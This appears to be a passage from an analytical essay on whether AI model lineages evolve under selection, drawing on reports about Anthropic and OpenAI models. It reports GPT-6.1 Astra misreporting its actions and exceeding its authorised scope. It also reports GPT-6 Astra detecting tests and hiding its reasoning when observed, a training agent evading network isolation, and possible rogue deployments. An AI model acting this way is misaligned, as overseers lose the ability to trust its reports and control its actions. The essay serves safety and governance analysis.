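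Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about the third link, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. That is below the threshold, even with a fourfold figure that they think is very likely too high.

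A loop that can't sustain itself may still amplify improvements that come from outside it. At 9% per point, the product of the elasticities is about 0.56, so an outside improvement of one unit eventually leads to another 0.56, then 0.32 and so on, totaling about 2.3. On these figures, AI would more than double the long-run effect of adding researchers or chips. If engineers had become only twice as productive, the total would be about 1.4.

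The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation therefore can't rule out that the loop has recently become self-sustaining, although the probable exaggeration in the survey makes this less likely.

Shortages could weaken the loop again. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a model that thinks of ten times as many experiments doesn't increase the number of chips available to run them. The possible gain from some improvements is also small. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Human review is already a limit at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code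 as quickly as Claude writes it.

### How long a generation lasts

Release dates roughly show how quickly these lineages turn over. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and by May 2026 the company also had Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so new versions were about three months apart. OpenAI moved faster: it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in early September, added two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

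In the worked example based on the Price equation, selection would take a year to raise the average effort spent on resources by one percentage point if each generation lasted three months. But the example assumed a large population of makers. A company keeps only a handful of models in use, so its design decisions and luck would easily outweigh such weak selection.

Public releases correspond only loosely to generations of models. Companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating such research. Generations also overlap. OpenAI had tested and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it had almost certainly begun work on the later model before the earlier one came out.

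A new version number doesn't show whether a model was trained from scratch or by further training an old one. This matters because hidden traits, such as the preference for owls in Vo and colleagues' experiment, may fade less when a model inherits its predecessor's weights. A model can also have several makers, if one wrote its training code, another produced its data and a third scored its answers.

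A more accurate measure of a generation would be the time from when a model starts work on its successor to when that successor starts work on the next. Such a generation could be much shorter than the gap between releases, and a model that no customer used could still be an ancestor.

### What OpenAI discarded and kept of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra may turn out to be an ancestor of this kind. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the release because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch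 Over Safety Concerns*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that it also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report in *The Wall Street Journal* did not identify.

At least some of this looks like a side effect of redesign. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that the model was less prone to "laziness", meaning stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. Presumably OpenAI wanted a more persistent model and the overstepping came with that, although the company still planned to investigate the cause.

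OpenAI cancelled the public release but planned to keep refining the underlying model, and that work could shape later versions of GPT-6. For selection, the cancellation is a much milder penalty than it sounds, because *w* in the Price equation counts a maker's successors, not its customers. A shelved model that developers build on therefore has a higher *w* than a model that sells well but that they abandon.

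Whether the faults stay in the lineage depends on where they came from. If the last stage of training caused them, OpenAI could remove them by returning to an earlier copy of the weights. If they were already in the underlying model, every version built on it would start with them. OpenAI would then have to train them out and confirm the repair with tests it had kept out of training, as Anthropic did when Claude repaired faults in other models.

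The faults could also affect successors that inherit none of GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, if OpenAI's researchers used the model in their own work. Jain said the standard is particularly high for models released to users, which suggests that a model could fail it and still be acceptable inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. When models help to build each other, this internal check is more important than the one before release, because a model that misreports an experiment to a researcher may influence how the next model is trained, while misreporting work to a customer may spoil one project.

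OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra differently. In August it slowed the model's development because of its hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it released the model the following month. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in safety tests between those dates, GPT-6 Astra recognized around half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe.

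Two decisions are too few to establish a policy. But a developer that rejects models with visible faults, and accepts models whose good behaviour it can't interpret, could favour faults that tests don't reveal. This would resemble the filter on number lists in Vo and colleagues' owl experiment.

### Customers, benchmarks and rivals

OpenAI's managers made the final decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers, benchmarks and rival companies influence what managers want. How strongly customers select among models depends on how much the models differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. On this scale, which is also used in chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. DeepSeek's model was 79 points behind Anthropic's,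 which would still give Anthropic's only about 61% of the votes.

When quality is this close, customers can't select strongly on it, and Stanford HAI finds that competition is shifting towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Customers may also select for persistence. Someone who asks an agent to finish a job sees at once if it gives up halfway, but may never learn that it used a tool without permission. If so, customers would favour the persistence that OpenAI tried to strengthen in GPT-6.1 Astra, and its side effect, using tools without permission, would do little to deter them.

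Benchmarks affect selection earlier, while developers are still deciding which training methods to keep. Stanford HAI reports that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to be hard for years. Once every leading model scores near 100%, a test no longer distinguishes them, so developers move to new tests, which may reward different traits. Benchmarks are therefore less likely to push a lineage steadily in one direction, except towards traits that help on nearly all of them, such as the ability to work longer without help.

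Competition makes it harder for a company to reject a model. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. It adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rule like that would let the least careful company influence which models the others select.

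OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite this pressure, which contradicts the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument. But resisting the pressure was fairly easy, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI could still sell one of the best models available. A company whose current model had fallen behind would have had more to lose.

### Whether these systems could become a lineage of their own

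Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose assessing five properties of a model together with its tools, memory and surroundings. The next table applies their assessment to the companies' records and adds a column showing who controls each property.

| Property | Example from the records | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Creating copies or new instances | About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and agents can delegate to other agents | The company |
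| Changes that persist | Merged code; the underlying model of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company |
| Ways of producing variation | Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code | Claude, working towards people's goals |
| Selection pressure | Safety tests, benchmarks and sales | Managers and customers, with some scoring by models |
| Access to the outside world | An OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot from a supposedly offline training run | The company, imperfectly |

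All five properties are present in some form, so the assessment, used as a checklist, would already classify these systems as evolvable. That classification is too blunt to help a regulator. The last column matters more, because people still control most of the process, as breeders do, and the danger would come from losing control of several properties together.

Rana and Singh propose more selective limits on release. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised. They would require isolated test environments, independent logs of risky actions, variants that a developer can revoke, and shutdown tests planned in advance.

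OpenAI's incident on 20 September would have scored poorly on isolation and shutdown. An agent in training got around the network restrictions through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. The article adds that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The agent only consulted a chatbot. If it and its copies had each been able to copy themselves every ten minutes, two and a half hours would have allowed 15 doublings, or about 33,000 copies.

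Anthropic checks every action of its agents before they carry it out. In August its monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion made that month. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, but only about 50 cases a week reach a person. Machines therefore do nearly all the checking as well as much of the work, and a fault that the agents and the monitors had both inherited from a common ancestor could pass unnoticed. These records are also not the independent logs that Rana and Singh ask for, because Anthropic runs the monitors. However, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

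Rana and Singh would also make developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters (small add-ons to a network), merged models, reward models and deployment settings. This list omits the underlying model, which is what OpenAI retained for GPT-6.1 Astra. The records should also include every saved copy of the main weights, the data that went into each copy, and the earlier models that wrote code for it or scored its answers. An investigator could then trace which later models descended from a version that had failed its tests, and check them for the same faults.

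Self-replication evaluations have found that some models can copy themselves when they have suitable access to computers, but have not shown that the copies could survive determined efforts to remove them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.
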